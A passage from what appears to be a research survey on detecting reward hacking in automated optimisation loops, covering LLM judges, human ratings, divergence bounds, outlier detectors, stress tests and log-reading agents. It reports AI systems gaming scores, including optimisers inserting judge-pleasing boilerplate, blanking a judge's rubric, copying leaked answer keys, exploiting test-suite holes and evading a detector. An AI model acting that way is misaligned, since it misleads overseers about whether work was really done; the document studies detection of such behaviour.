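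Those results are compatible with Zhou's. Coste's reward models differed mainly in their random seeds, so combining them could remove errors that came from the seed. Taking the lowest score protects the loop as long as at least one member does not overrate the output. In Zhou's experiment, the loop found many wrong answers that all three families overrated. The disagreement penalty is limited in the same way when used as a warning signal, because it stays small when every member makes the same mistake.

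### Rules that a judge cannot overrule

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes more fully the prompt that raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% without making the system more precise. The optimiser (the model that proposes changes) had told the system to begin every explanation with a stock paragraph containing the terms the judge rewarded. The paper also describes other cases from several months of running loops that rewrite prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts.

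In another case, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, and the program that read them silently filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original judge's ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken prompt.

In Wahi's later design, a language model still reviews each proposed change, but simple mechanical checks run first and the model cannot overrule them. The checks limit the number of edits and examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that software can still parse the edited prompt and that the specified output format is unchanged. Over about 50 rounds, the system's automatic safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical checks and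 the model's review but then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Two of the rejections may have been mistakes, because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per round while the mechanical check allowed only one. Each of these rejections led to one more attempt, which is a minor setback compared with keeping a broken prompt. Wahi does not report how many sound changes the safeguards rejected overall, so the 13 cases do not give a false-stop rate.

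Wahi also splits each larger set of cases once, before the run starts, and hides the held-out part from the optimiser and the reviewer. In the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of a general improvement, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. Wahi held out four to eight cases from some of the smaller sets and none from the others. A frozen split also does little against the stock paragraph, because the same judge grades both parts.

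Another safeguard is a test item with a deliberately wrong answer key. The idea came from an accidental error in a set of 47 contract cases, where one answer key required the system to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet some runs passed all 47 cases. The agents had found saved results from earlier runs and copied the expected answers. Without access to files, the same system passed 68.1% of the cases. Wahi now plants an item like this in test sets and treats a perfect score as a sign that answers have leaked.

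A mis-keyed item can reveal a leak through a route nobody has thought of, unless the agent deliberately fails that item. It does not detect a prompt that merely suits the judge's taste. The item should not be among the cases the optimiser learns from, or the loop may adopt the wrong answer as a rule. This happened in another set, where an accidental labelling error marked a correct warning about missing tax clauses as a mistake, and the loop removed the tax rules from the prompt to match the label.

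### Access to facts

Wahi's reviewer approved six harmful changes because a judge that only reads a proposed change has to guess its effects. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) measured how much this matters.

Park and Choi gave an agent six rounds to edit a web page so that more visitors would sign up. They simulated the visitors with a formula based on four features of the page: whether it had a clear button, how much data it loaded, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent could not see the formula or reach the computer that ran it. One version of the loop kept any change the agent called an improvement. Another left the decision to a stronger language model, which read the whole page, the change and its own earlier decisions. A third kept a change only if simulated signups rose. Each version ran three times, for a total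 of 54 rounds.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. The stronger model did only slightly better than the agent's own claims. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for the stronger model's 18 rounds.

| | Judge rejected the change | Judge accepted the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signups did not rise | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Signups rose | 3 | 5 | 8 |

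Four of the nine changes the judge accepted (44%) made the page worse, and it rejected three of the eight real improvements (38%). As a detector of false progress, it had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 63%. Accepting nine changes at random would have done at least this well about a third of the time.

The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a redesigned opening section with a list of benefits because the page looked cleaner and easier to use, but the extra material made the page slower to load and signups fell by 23. The judge could work out the size of the page but not how strongly visitors would react to it.

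On a second task, the same judge had all the information it needed. The page had to contain a form, an email field and a submit button, have exactly three steps, and use 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted every change that met more of these requirements and rejected every other change. This fits the EvilGenie results, in which good judges caught most of the cheating by reading the submitted code. Half of the changes the agent called improvements achieved nothing, so its claims were no more reliable than on the first task.

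The choice of judge also affected the final number of signups. The runs started at 33 simulated signups. Those that relied on the agent's claims peaked at 95 on average, then fell to 77 as later changes did harm. The runs with the stronger judge ended at 87, and those that checked signups directly ended at 113. In an extra set of runs, Park and Choi told the agent only whether each change had passed, and those runs ended at 110.

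This was a small pilot with one agent model, three runs per version and a formula that the researchers wrote. A different formula would change the size of the effect, and a loop that keeps a change only when signups rise cannot, by definition, accept a fall in signups. Signups are also a proxy, and once a loop selects on a fact, it can exploit that fact like any other score. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, signups rose by seven. The judge rejected this change because it would bring in unverified accounts, and the owner of a real website might well agree.

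### Human raters

For many products, what matters is whether people like the result. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes an attempt to use human ratings to judge the results of Karpathy's loop. Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 ran 50 experiments on training a small chat model. The loop's score measured how often the chat model agreed with GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers, and an untrained model scores 0.500. A researcher then spent about five minutes asking the same Claude model to review the results and propose something new, which led to two more training recipes. Finally, 305 people made 1,507 comparisons between answers from five models without knowing which model wrote each answer.

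| Model | Loop's score | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Default recipe | 0.464 | 52.7% |
| Loop's final recipe | 0.492 | 52.1% |
| First recipe after the conversation | 0.628 | 66.4% |
| Second recipe after the conversation | 0.648 | 59.7% |

The human raters clearly preferred the two later recipes to the untrained model. The two earlier recipes were worse than no training by the loop's own score, but the raters slightly preferred the models trained with them, and that difference was within the margin of error.

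Prolific reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the loop's score and the overall human ranking of the four recipes. With only four recipes, a random ordering does at least as well one time in six. The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two recipes. Prolific suggests that the score starts to reward answers that are too much like GPT-4's, and participants did complain about long and robotic answers. However, when people compared the top two recipes directly, they chose the one with the higher loop score 52.1% of the time, with a margin of error of about nine points. Prolific also retrained each recipe for longer before collecting the ratings, so the scores and the ratings do not describe exactly the same models.

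A small number of human ratings can thus confirm a large gain, but measuring a small difference takes many more. Each pair of models received about 150 ratings. Reducing the margin of error to two points would take about 2,400, even if raters never called the answers equal. Collecting that many at every step would be too expensive for a loop that improves by a point or two at a time.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), auditors checked human reviewers and a language-model judge against the same reference labels. The human reviewers' scores improved by 0.11 to 0.16 during the project, so their earlier ratings were less reliable than their later ones. The judge scored higher than the human reviewers on one criterion, how well a reply covered the relevant knowledge.

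### Calibrating a judge with human scores

Human raters have less to do if their ratings are used to correct a judge that then grades everything else. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software projects until it gave exactly the same score as senior engineers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 projects, agreement was only 51.9%. If the judge still matched the engineers on 12 of the original 15, it matched the reference scores on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Those 39 reference scores came from a language model calibrated on the engineers' scores, so some of the drop may reflect that model's errors. Either way, agreement on the cases used for tuning is weak evidence of agreement on new ones.

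*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that averaging several calls to a judge made its scores steadier but no more accurate. Two models that tracked human scores equally well differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. If the stopping rule uses a fixed pass mark, an unusually harsh judge can trigger a false stop. In the audit, calibrating on 30 to 100 human-scored essays was enough to remove most of the error that calibration could correct.

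Calibration can also become invalid when the judge changes. In the same audit, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Regularly rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays caught four of the five shifts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that the direction of a shift can depend on what the judge reads. Claude Opus 5.5 recommended acceptance 17 percentage points more often than Opus 4.6 when the models read only written critiques of research papers, but 14 points less often when they could also read the papers.

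Upgrading the judge in the middle of a run could look like a sudden improvement or a sudden onset of exploitation, even though the work had not changed. A team can avoid this by using the same version of the judge for the whole run. If the provider withdraws that version, the team can rescore the saved candidates with its replacement so that all the scores come from the same judge.

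## Changes in the outputs and inside the model

Outside judges and human raters have to keep scoring outputs for as long as the loop runs. A monitor can compute other signals at every step from the outputs, the loop's own scorer or the model's internal state, without a gold score. Several of these signals still need labelled examples before the run starts.

### Distance from the starting version

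A loop that exploits its score has to change its outputs, so a team can set an alarm for when the outputs have moved far from those of the starting version. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues used to put their runs on one scale. A team can estimate it by sampling outputs from the current version and comparing their log-probabilities under both versions. This works for weight training and for prompt optimisation, where the same model is run with the old prompt and the new one. It does not suit a loop that refines a single program, because one program is not a distribution.

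For best-of-n, the formula given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on the divergence. The divergence is very close to this bound for long texts, where samples almost never repeat, but is lower when there are few possible outputs. In the example with five outputs, the bound at n = 8 is 1.20 and the divergence is 1.11. Limiting n therefore limits the divergence, although the bound keeps rising slowly as n grows.

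Training software often reports the divergence as an average per token, which makes it look small. An average of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over an answer of 500 tokens. This may explain why the legal-reasoning model described earlier got so much worse even though its reported divergence was so small.

### What a small divergence guarantees

Wahi shows that a small divergence limits how much the gap between proxy and gold scores can have grown. Let e(y) be the proxy's error on output y, meaning its proxy score minus its true score, and let M be the difference between the largest and smallest possible errors. Write p₀(y) and p(y) for the chance of output y under the starting and current versions. The gap is the average error, so its change is

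change in gap = Σ (p(y) − p₀(y)) · e(y).

Both sets of chances add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from every error leaves this sum unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint of the range puts every error between −M/2 and M/2. The sum therefore cannot exceed, in either direction,

(M/2) · Σ |p(y) − p₀(y)|.

Half of that last sum is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the chances that the two versions give to any set of outputs. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that this distance is at most √(d/2), where d is the KL divergence. Hence

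|change in gap| ≤ M√(d/2).

The same steps work for many tasks at once if d is the average divergence over tasks and the mix of tasks stays the same.

The guarantee is useful only for very small changes. If M = 1, it rules out a rise of more than 0.05 in the gap only when the divergence is at most 0.005, and even best-of-2 can reach a divergence of 0.19. Once the divergence passes 2, the guarantee rules nothing out, because the formula allows a change larger than M and the gap can't change by more than M anyway. For best-of-n, the upper bound on the divergence passes 2 at n = 20.

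The formula's bound can also be very loose. In the five-output example, proxy A's errors range from −0.10 to 0.90, so M is 1. At n = 8, the formula allows the gap to change by up to 0.75, but it changes by only 0.10.

Loops that rewrite prompts often limit the number of edits per round instead. Wahi points out that this does not limit the divergence, because one new line can change most of a model's replies while a long addition may change very few. Small edits also accumulate over many rounds. Wahi recommends recording the prompt's total length and the cumulative change, and measuring how the replies shift on a separate set of inputs.

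### Why distance makes a poor alarm

The bound limits how bad things can be at a given distance, but a version that has moved further isn't necessarily exploiting its score more. Wahi gives a counterexample with three outputs. All three are worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. The starting version produces each a third of the time.

| Version | Chances of the three outputs | KL divergence | Proxy score | True score |
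|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| A | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0 |
| B | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 | 0 |

Version A has moved about 21 times as far as version B by this measure, but away from the overrated output. Version B has moved slightly towards that output, and B's higher proxy score comes entirely from the proxy's error. An alarm set at a divergence of 0.1 would stop A and leave B running.

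No loop would choose version A, because its proxy score is lower than the starting version's. The five-output example avoids this problem, since best-of-n always selects for a higher proxy score. Calculating the divergence for the example's two proxies gives the following.

| Proxy | Draws | KL divergence | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 1 | 0 | 0.309 |
| A | 8 | 1.11 | 0.680 |
| A | 100 | 3.35 | 0.290 |
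| B | 2 | 0.17 | 0.179 |
| B | 8 | 0.67 | 0.003 |

The true score peaks at a divergence of 1.11 under proxy A, but under proxy B the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), even when the loop returns only the worthless output a. A divergence threshold high enough to let the loop reach its peak under proxy A would therefore never stop it under proxy B. Proxy B's largest error is on an output the model already produced half the time, so the loop can exploit that error with little divergence.

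Genuine improvement also changes a model's outputs, so a threshold on divergence alone is a weak basis for halting a run. A model that learns to answer in a new language, follow a new output format or show its working will diverge a long way from its starting version. A sudden jump in divergence is still a good reason to look at some outputs, and a very small divergence measured over whole outputs is some reassurance.

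### Length, formatting and repeated phrases

Simple counts can show what kind of change has taken place. A monitor can track average output length, how many outputs use headings or bullet points, and how often the same phrase recurs. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe exploiting such surface features as the most common kind of reward hacking. They argue that these features survive when a complex preference is reduced to one number, and that producing more of them takes less effort than doing better work.

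Counting features of the outputs works well when someone knows which features to count. A list of repeated phrases would have exposed the optimiser that instructed a system to begin every explanation with a stock paragraph. The same list would also include legitimate repetition, such as a required legal notice.

Length is a less reliable guide. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) used it as a baseline on 1,200 human-labelled cases in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. A detector based only on word and sentence counts had a precision of 52.1%, so nearly half its alarms were false, and a recall (sensitivity) of 54.8%. One based on bullet points and headings did only slightly better, with 55.8% precision and 57.2% recall.

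Harder questions need longer answers, and a model that starts explaining its reasoning will write more. Useful headings raise the formatting count as much as useless ones. A rise in these counts is better evidence of metric exploitation when the task and the mix of questions have stayed the same, because there is then less legitimate reason for the style to change.

### Outliers inside a reward model

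Another approach looks for outputs that are unusual in ways that matter to human preferences, and ignores other differences. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM for this purpose. It compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers before predicting which response people would prefer. Training rewards the model for keeping information that predicts the preference and penalises it for keeping anything else about the text.

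The detector compares new responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. It first computes the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the starting model's lists of numbers. The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and which ones vary together. For a new response with list s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measures distance relative to normal variation. If one number usually varies by 10 and another by 1, a shift of 5 is unremarkable in the first and extreme in the second. In a test on one model and one dataset, Miao and colleagues found that this distance clearly separated exploiting responses from the rest, while straight-line distance and the angle between the lists did not.

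If the starting model's lists follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are numbers in the list. Each response then has a p-value, which is the chance that a response from the starting model would lie at least as far out. Miao and colleagues suggest counting a response as an outlier if its p-value is below 0.01. With 128 numbers, D² averages 128 for the starting model's responses, and the cut-off is about 168. The detector's summary statistic, MOP, is the share of responses beyond the cut-off.

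In theory, about 1% of ordinary responses fall beyond the cut-off. Miao and colleagues also discard the most extreme responses before estimating the normal range, which could raise that share. A team should therefore measure MOP on fresh responses from its own starting model before deciding what value counts as high.

When Miao and colleagues trained chat models against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Late in training, GPT-4 also judged that the models won less often against their starting versions. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as exploiting the reward lay far outside the normal range, and the pattern held across 15 datasets.

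These labels cover only some kinds of exploitation. GPT-4 was told to flag responses that were very repetitive, refused harmless questions out of excessive caution, or went off topic. A fluent, relevant but false answer meets none of these criteria, so the experiments do not show whether such an answer would be an outlier. The main results are also charts of distances and win rates, which cannot be used to calculate the sensitivity or specificity of a rule for halting a run.

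Miao and colleagues tested MOP as a stopping signal on one model, Llama2-7B, and two sets of questions. Stopping early on this signal produced a better model than full training against the standard reward model, with or without a KL penalty. They present the win rates only in a chart, and their account of the test does not specify what level of MOP triggered the stop. The result is encouraging evidence that the signal can arrive in time to be useful, but another team could not reproduce the stopping rule from that account.

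Miao and colleagues tested the method on four models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. They did not test it on responses like those of current models, which are far more varied and include long chains of reasoning and sequences of actions.

A team can use the detector on a run that optimises a reward model other than InfoRM. It still has to train InfoRM, because outliers in the internal representation of a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to exploitation.

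A real improvement could also trigger this alarm. If the starting model rarely gave complete proofs or worked calculations, a version that has learned to give them may produce responses well outside the old range. A change in the mix of questions could have the same effect. In Miao and colleagues' runs, normal responses stayed close to the starting model's, but those runs trained models only to be helpful and harmless in short conversations.

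### Changing the form, then the content

MOP compares new outputs with old ones, whereas the Evaluator Stress Test, the main proposal of Akter and colleagues, examines why a single output got its score. It has the loop's own judge score ten altered copies of the output. Five change the form but keep the content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, with the length held within 5% of the original. The other five keep the form but rewrite the content, by paraphrasing it or extracting the key information.

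Let F be the average drop in score when the form changes and C the average drop when the content changes. The test computes

G = F / (F + C),

with a tiny constant added below the line to prevent division by zero. A high G means that the score depended mostly on form. Akter and colleagues raise an alarm when G exceeds 0.6.

In two examples, the judge's scores are nearly the same. A clear summary scored 8.1 out of 10 from the judge and 7.9 from people, with F = 0.08 and C = 0.15, so G is 0.35 and there is no alarm. A repetitive answer full of bullet points scored 8.2 from the judge and 5.1 from people. Changing its form lowered the score by 0.31, while changing its content raised it by 0.12, so F is 0.31, C is −0.12, and G is 0.31/0.19, or 1.63.

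That second value is above the threshold, but it exposes a flaw in the formula. Akter and colleagues state that G always lies between 0 and 1, which is true only if neither change raises the score. Suppose rewriting the same answer had raised its score by 0.40. G would be 0.31/(0.31 − 0.40), or about −3.4, and the test would miss an even clearer case of exploitation. A team using the test should look at F and C separately.

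The content changes are weaker than the name suggests because automatic checks are supposed to reject any altered copy, in either set, that no longer means the same as the original. A paraphrase that passes has new wording but much the same content. Deleting an important fact or inserting an error would test more directly whether the judge responds to content.

#### How accurate it is

For language models, Akter and colleagues report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall. They trained models on four tasks: summarising, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and answering long questions with citations. Three people labelled each of 1,200 pairs of responses, 300 per task, and agreed well. Those overall figures are identical to the results for summarising with GPT-4 as the judge, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in the same table. Other tables give 71.7% and 75.2% for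 all 1,200 cases, which are more plausible as overall results.

People labelled about 205 of the cases (17.1%) as exploitation. At the lower pair of figures, the detector would catch about 154 of them and raise about 61 false alarms on the other 995 cases. Its specificity would be about 94%, but more than a quarter of its alarms would be wrong.

These results come from three detectors used together: the stress test, one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and one that checks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. The second detector requires human scores, so the combined system still depends on gold scores. Akter and colleagues also measured how much each of the first two detectors caught alone.

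| Kind of exploit | Stress test | Correlation with human scores | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident falsehoods | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test is therefore good only at detecting exploits that depend on the form of the output. A false statement remains false whether it is written as a bullet point or a paragraph, so changing the form doesn't help the monitor detect it. For the last three kinds of exploit, which the researchers built from 150 examples each, nearly all the detection came from comparing the judge's judgments with people's.

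The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for reinforcement learning agents in games and simulations. The corresponding test for these agents changes something they might exploit, such as the simulation's physics, and checks whether the high reward disappears. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from 15 environments. But *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two figures for a set of six detectors. At least two of the six compare the training reward with the true objective, which is unavailable in most real runs. The reinforcement learning result is therefore poor evidence for either the stress test or monitoring without a gold score.

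#### Honest changes in form

The stress test can wrongly flag good formatting as exploitation. Numbered steps make instructions easier to follow, so a judge may be right to lower the score when they are removed. Akter and colleagues suggest that this explains the slightly lower accuracy on instruction following. In a set of genuine improvements, 3.2% triggered a false alarm.

Faulty copies also cause false alarms. The false-alarm rate was 18.3% when the altered copies failed the automatic checks on meaning and 6.2% when they passed. Most of the failures came from summaries that heavily compress a long text. The researchers had a person check these cases, which brought the rate down to 4.2%.

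A loop could also learn to evade the test. When Akter and colleagues trained models with a description of the detector and told them to evade it, the detector's precision fell to 65.9% and its recall to 68.7%. That is a moderate loss, and a loop has less opportunity to adapt to the test if it never receives the results.

### Asking the model about known exploits

A model may learn to recognise an exploit before it uses one often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured this ability, which they call PRIME, during reinforcement learning on programming problems. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. The proxy score was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known holes. A program could exploit them by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, exiting before the tests finished, or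 adding a file that changed how the tests ran. The gold score came from a complete test suite.

Before using the method, a team needs a fixed set of programs that pass the flawed tests and fail the complete ones. At each checkpoint, the researchers showed these programs to the model in training and asked it whether the program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what would make the tests accept a wrong answer. Two other language models graded each reply from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

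| Training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model began to judge correctness well |
| 47 | It began to predict what the tests would accept |
| About 100 | The gold pass rate peaked at 49% |
| 103 | It began to explain the exploits |
| 124 | The PRIME score crossed 0.35 |
| 164 | Sustained exploitation began |

Beigi and colleagues define sustained exploitation as at least 25% of the model's outputs being exploits at two evaluations in a row. The PRIME score triggered an alarm 40 steps before that happened. But the gold pass rate had peaked about 24 steps before the alarm, so a team that went back to the version at step 124 would have missed the best one. The alarm warns that exploitation is about to become common, but it comes too late to show when improvement ends.

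The PRIME score helped predict later exploits better than counting current ones alone. Among 200 checkpoints from before the onset, some had a high PRIME score although fewer than 5% of their outputs were exploits. Twenty steps later, their exploit rate averaged 37%. Checkpoints with a low PRIME score and an exploit rate of 15 to 30% averaged only 25% twenty steps later.

Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. They chose it to describe runs they had already seen, although nearby thresholds gave the same order of events. They do not report how often it would raise an alarm in runs that never turn to exploitation.

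One of their experiments suggests that false stops could be common. At about step 180, with 40% of outputs exploiting the tests, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score and continued training. Exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. An alarm set at 0.35 would still have flagged the run after exploitation had nearly stopped. The score also stayed at about 0.73 when they closed all three holes in the tests.

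An alarm would still be informative in such a run. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps of training without them, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model had kept the ability to exploit the tests and used it once doing so was rewarded again. A high PRIME score therefore measures what a model could do with a flawed metric, and a team still has to find out whether its own metric has a flaw the model can exploit.

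Ordinary skill would also raise the score, since a good code reviewer should be able to explain why a wrong program passes a weak test. A strong current model could probably do this before training begins, so its score would start high and have little room to rise. The method also depends on knowing some exploits in advance, so it may miss one that nobody has thought of.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for the same abilities in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a question. For each ability, they subtracted the average activations for low-scoring replies from the average for high-scoring ones. The resulting direction separated high from low scores on new examples fairly well, at 0.85 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These signals appeared a few steps before the corresponding change in the model's replies.

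Removing all three directions from the activations cut the exploitation rate by 26 percentage points and left general coding accuracy almost unchanged, at 59% compared with 61%. This is good evidence that the directions are related to exploitation. However, the researchers calculated them from a checkpoint at step 200, after exploitation had begun. A team trying to detect the start of exploitation in a new run would need directions from an earlier run, and Beigi and colleagues do not test whether directions from one run work in another.

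### How much reasoning the score requires

A model that exploits its score may do less work than one that solves the task. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tests for this in models that write out their reasoning before answering. The tester cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer immediately at each one, and scores the answers. If a problem's answer has leaked into the prompt, a model that copies it can score well with almost none of its reasoning, while a model that works the problem out usually needs most of its reasoning.

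The area under the curve of score against the share of reasoning kept summarizes this in one number. In an invented example, the cuts keep 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. A model that works through the problem might score 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.95, for an area of 0.46. A model using a shortcut might score 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, for an area of 0.92. Both score 0.95 with their full reasoning, and the shortcut model's written reasoning may look just as sound.

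The test uses the loop's own score, so it doesn't need a gold score or a list of known exploits. It can work only when the exploit takes less reasoning than the task. A complicated exploit, such as a program that detects which test is running, may take as much reasoning as a genuine solution.

Easy problems produce a large area even without exploitation, as do problems the model memorized in earlier training. A model that has improved at the task may also reach the answer sooner or do more of the work without writing it down. Comparing the area for each problem with the starting model's area on the same problem removes the effect of easy problems, but it cannot show whether the model has learned a shortcut or improved at the task.

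## Reading the record of a run

Most loops save every candidate with its score, and many also save the agent's commands and messages. This log can reveal exploitation that no single output would. A single answer that ends with self-praise may be a quirk of style, but if such endings were rare at step 100 and almost universal at step 500, the loop has probably been rewarding them. The log can also show an agent repeatedly submitting nearly the same work, or describing its goal as doing the task early on and as raising the score later.

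### An agent that reads training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues built a log-reading agent called the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) and tested it on CHERRL, their testbed with biases planted in the judge. RHDA is a language model with tools for reading saved outputs, counting words and phrases, running its own code and keeping notes on its hypotheses. It receives each output's training step, prompt, proxy score and grading criteria, but not the clean score or the identity of the planted bias.

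In one attempt on the health questions with the word bias, RHDA sampled outputs from early, middle and late in training and noticed that later answers tended to close with a "feel free" phrase. It counted the phrase at a range of steps, then closely read the outputs from the stretch where the phrase became common. It put the onset at step 91, the same as the reference step.

The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, which received the same files and ran on four models. They also tried a fixed monitor that judged three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time. It read the model's written reasoning but not the scores. The errors below are summed over six runs. The first column gives the distance from the most frequent of the 12 onset estimates, and the second counts only the distance outside their range.

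| Detector | Error (steps) | Error outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |

The best version was off by an average of 20 steps per run. Most of its error came from the run with the format bias, where it was off by 82 steps and the reference estimates themselves span 142 steps. The fairest comparison is between RHDA and Claude Code when both ran on Qwen3.5-plus and read the same files. The gap between 120 and 198 in that comparison suggests that RHDA's search procedure helps.

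The ranking of the general coding agents is less reliable, because one wrong onset estimate can make up most of an agent's total error. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 put the onset of the format bias at step 121 instead of 301, which accounts for 180 of its 274 steps of error. On the other five runs its total was 94, compared with 158 for Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus and 38 for the best RHDA. The paper also describes its figures as averages over repeated attempts in one place and as "representative" predictions in another, so it is unclear how much the answers vary.

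A detector can identify when exploitation began but mistake its cause. RHDA with the larger Qwen model placed the start of the self-praise on health questions at step 459, one step early, but labelled it a format template. A team relying on that report would go back to a sound version but then fix the wrong flaw in the judge.

Detecting exploitation is also easier than determining when it began. When the researchers allowed RHDA only a few tool calls, it often put the onset near the end of the run. With another model, Qwen3-235B, it compared little more than the first and last checkpoints. It correctly detected exploitation, since the shortcut was everywhere by the last checkpoint, but it put the onset at step 631 instead of step 116.

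All six runs contained exploitation, so the results give no false-alarm rate. CHERRL also produced two runs without exploitation, which the appendices chart, but Wang, Hao and colleagues did not test any detector on them. RHDA can finish without raising an alarm, but nobody knows how often it would do so on a run without exploitation.

To check the reference dates, the researchers rated high-scoring outputs for the planted feature without knowing which step each came from. In four of the six runs, they found at least a weak form of it in 90% or more of the outputs sampled from before the onset. A detector that treats the mere presence of such a feature as exploitation would probably also flag runs without exploitation.

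RHDA also read complete logs after training had ended and used later steps to confirm that a shortcut had persisted. That suits a team choosing which version to go back to, but stopping a run in progress is harder because the later steps do not exist yet.

### What a log reader needs to see

Tests of other log readers do include honest runs, and their results vary widely. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated how suspicious each record of an agent's work looked. At a threshold that flagged 5% of 2,352 honest records, it caught 82% of the exploits. When the researchers removed the agents' commentary, leaving only their actions and the results, it caught 44%. Much of the evidence was therefore in the agents' comments on their actions, and an agent that writes less would be harder to catch.

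*BenchShield* (2026) reports a far worse result from a small sample. A model that read the task, the agent's actions and the outcome missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. The record lacked information, such as the grader's source code and a trace of how the grader reached its result, that was needed to tell whether a suspicious action had affected the score.

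Someone reading a log can also misattribute what it records. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a grader that wrote into the agent's record, so anyone analysing the agent was partly analysing the grader. To prevent this confusion, each entry needs to identify which component wrote it.

Known exploits are easier to find. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that auditing models from three families all flagged the gaming in five known cases. The models' instructions, however, listed four kinds of cheating taken from those same cases. The test therefore shows that current models can recognise an exploit described to them, but not that they would notice a new one.

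Comparing records with one another helps detect exploitation. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 coding sessions, 249 of them honest. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it read sessions singly and 63% when it read them in groups. The score averages performance on honest and exploiting sessions, and random guessing would get about 50%, so 63% is still modest. Detection improved when the groups contained more honest sessions. The models unanimously flagged 3.5% of the honest sessions, so the false-alarm rate of a single reading is at least that high.

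These sessions were synthetic, and the simulated user sometimes accepted an exploit without noticing it. The models often treated this acceptance as evidence that nothing was wrong.

*Hodoscope* (2026) compares the actions of different sets of agents without using a list of exploits. It groups similar actions, highlights those that one set takes much more often than another, and leaves a person to decide whether they are a problem. This revealed that a coding benchmark had left the projects' version history available to the agents. After a fix, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

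Two recent systems combine automated reading with human review. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), an agent checks each development record for six kinds of violation, such as obtaining protected test material, and people review everything it flags. *RSI-Master* (2026) similarly audits every submission and excludes the scores of those with confirmed violations when selecting a final model. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can remove false alarms but cannot find violations the agent missed.

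### Resubmitting work to get a lucky score

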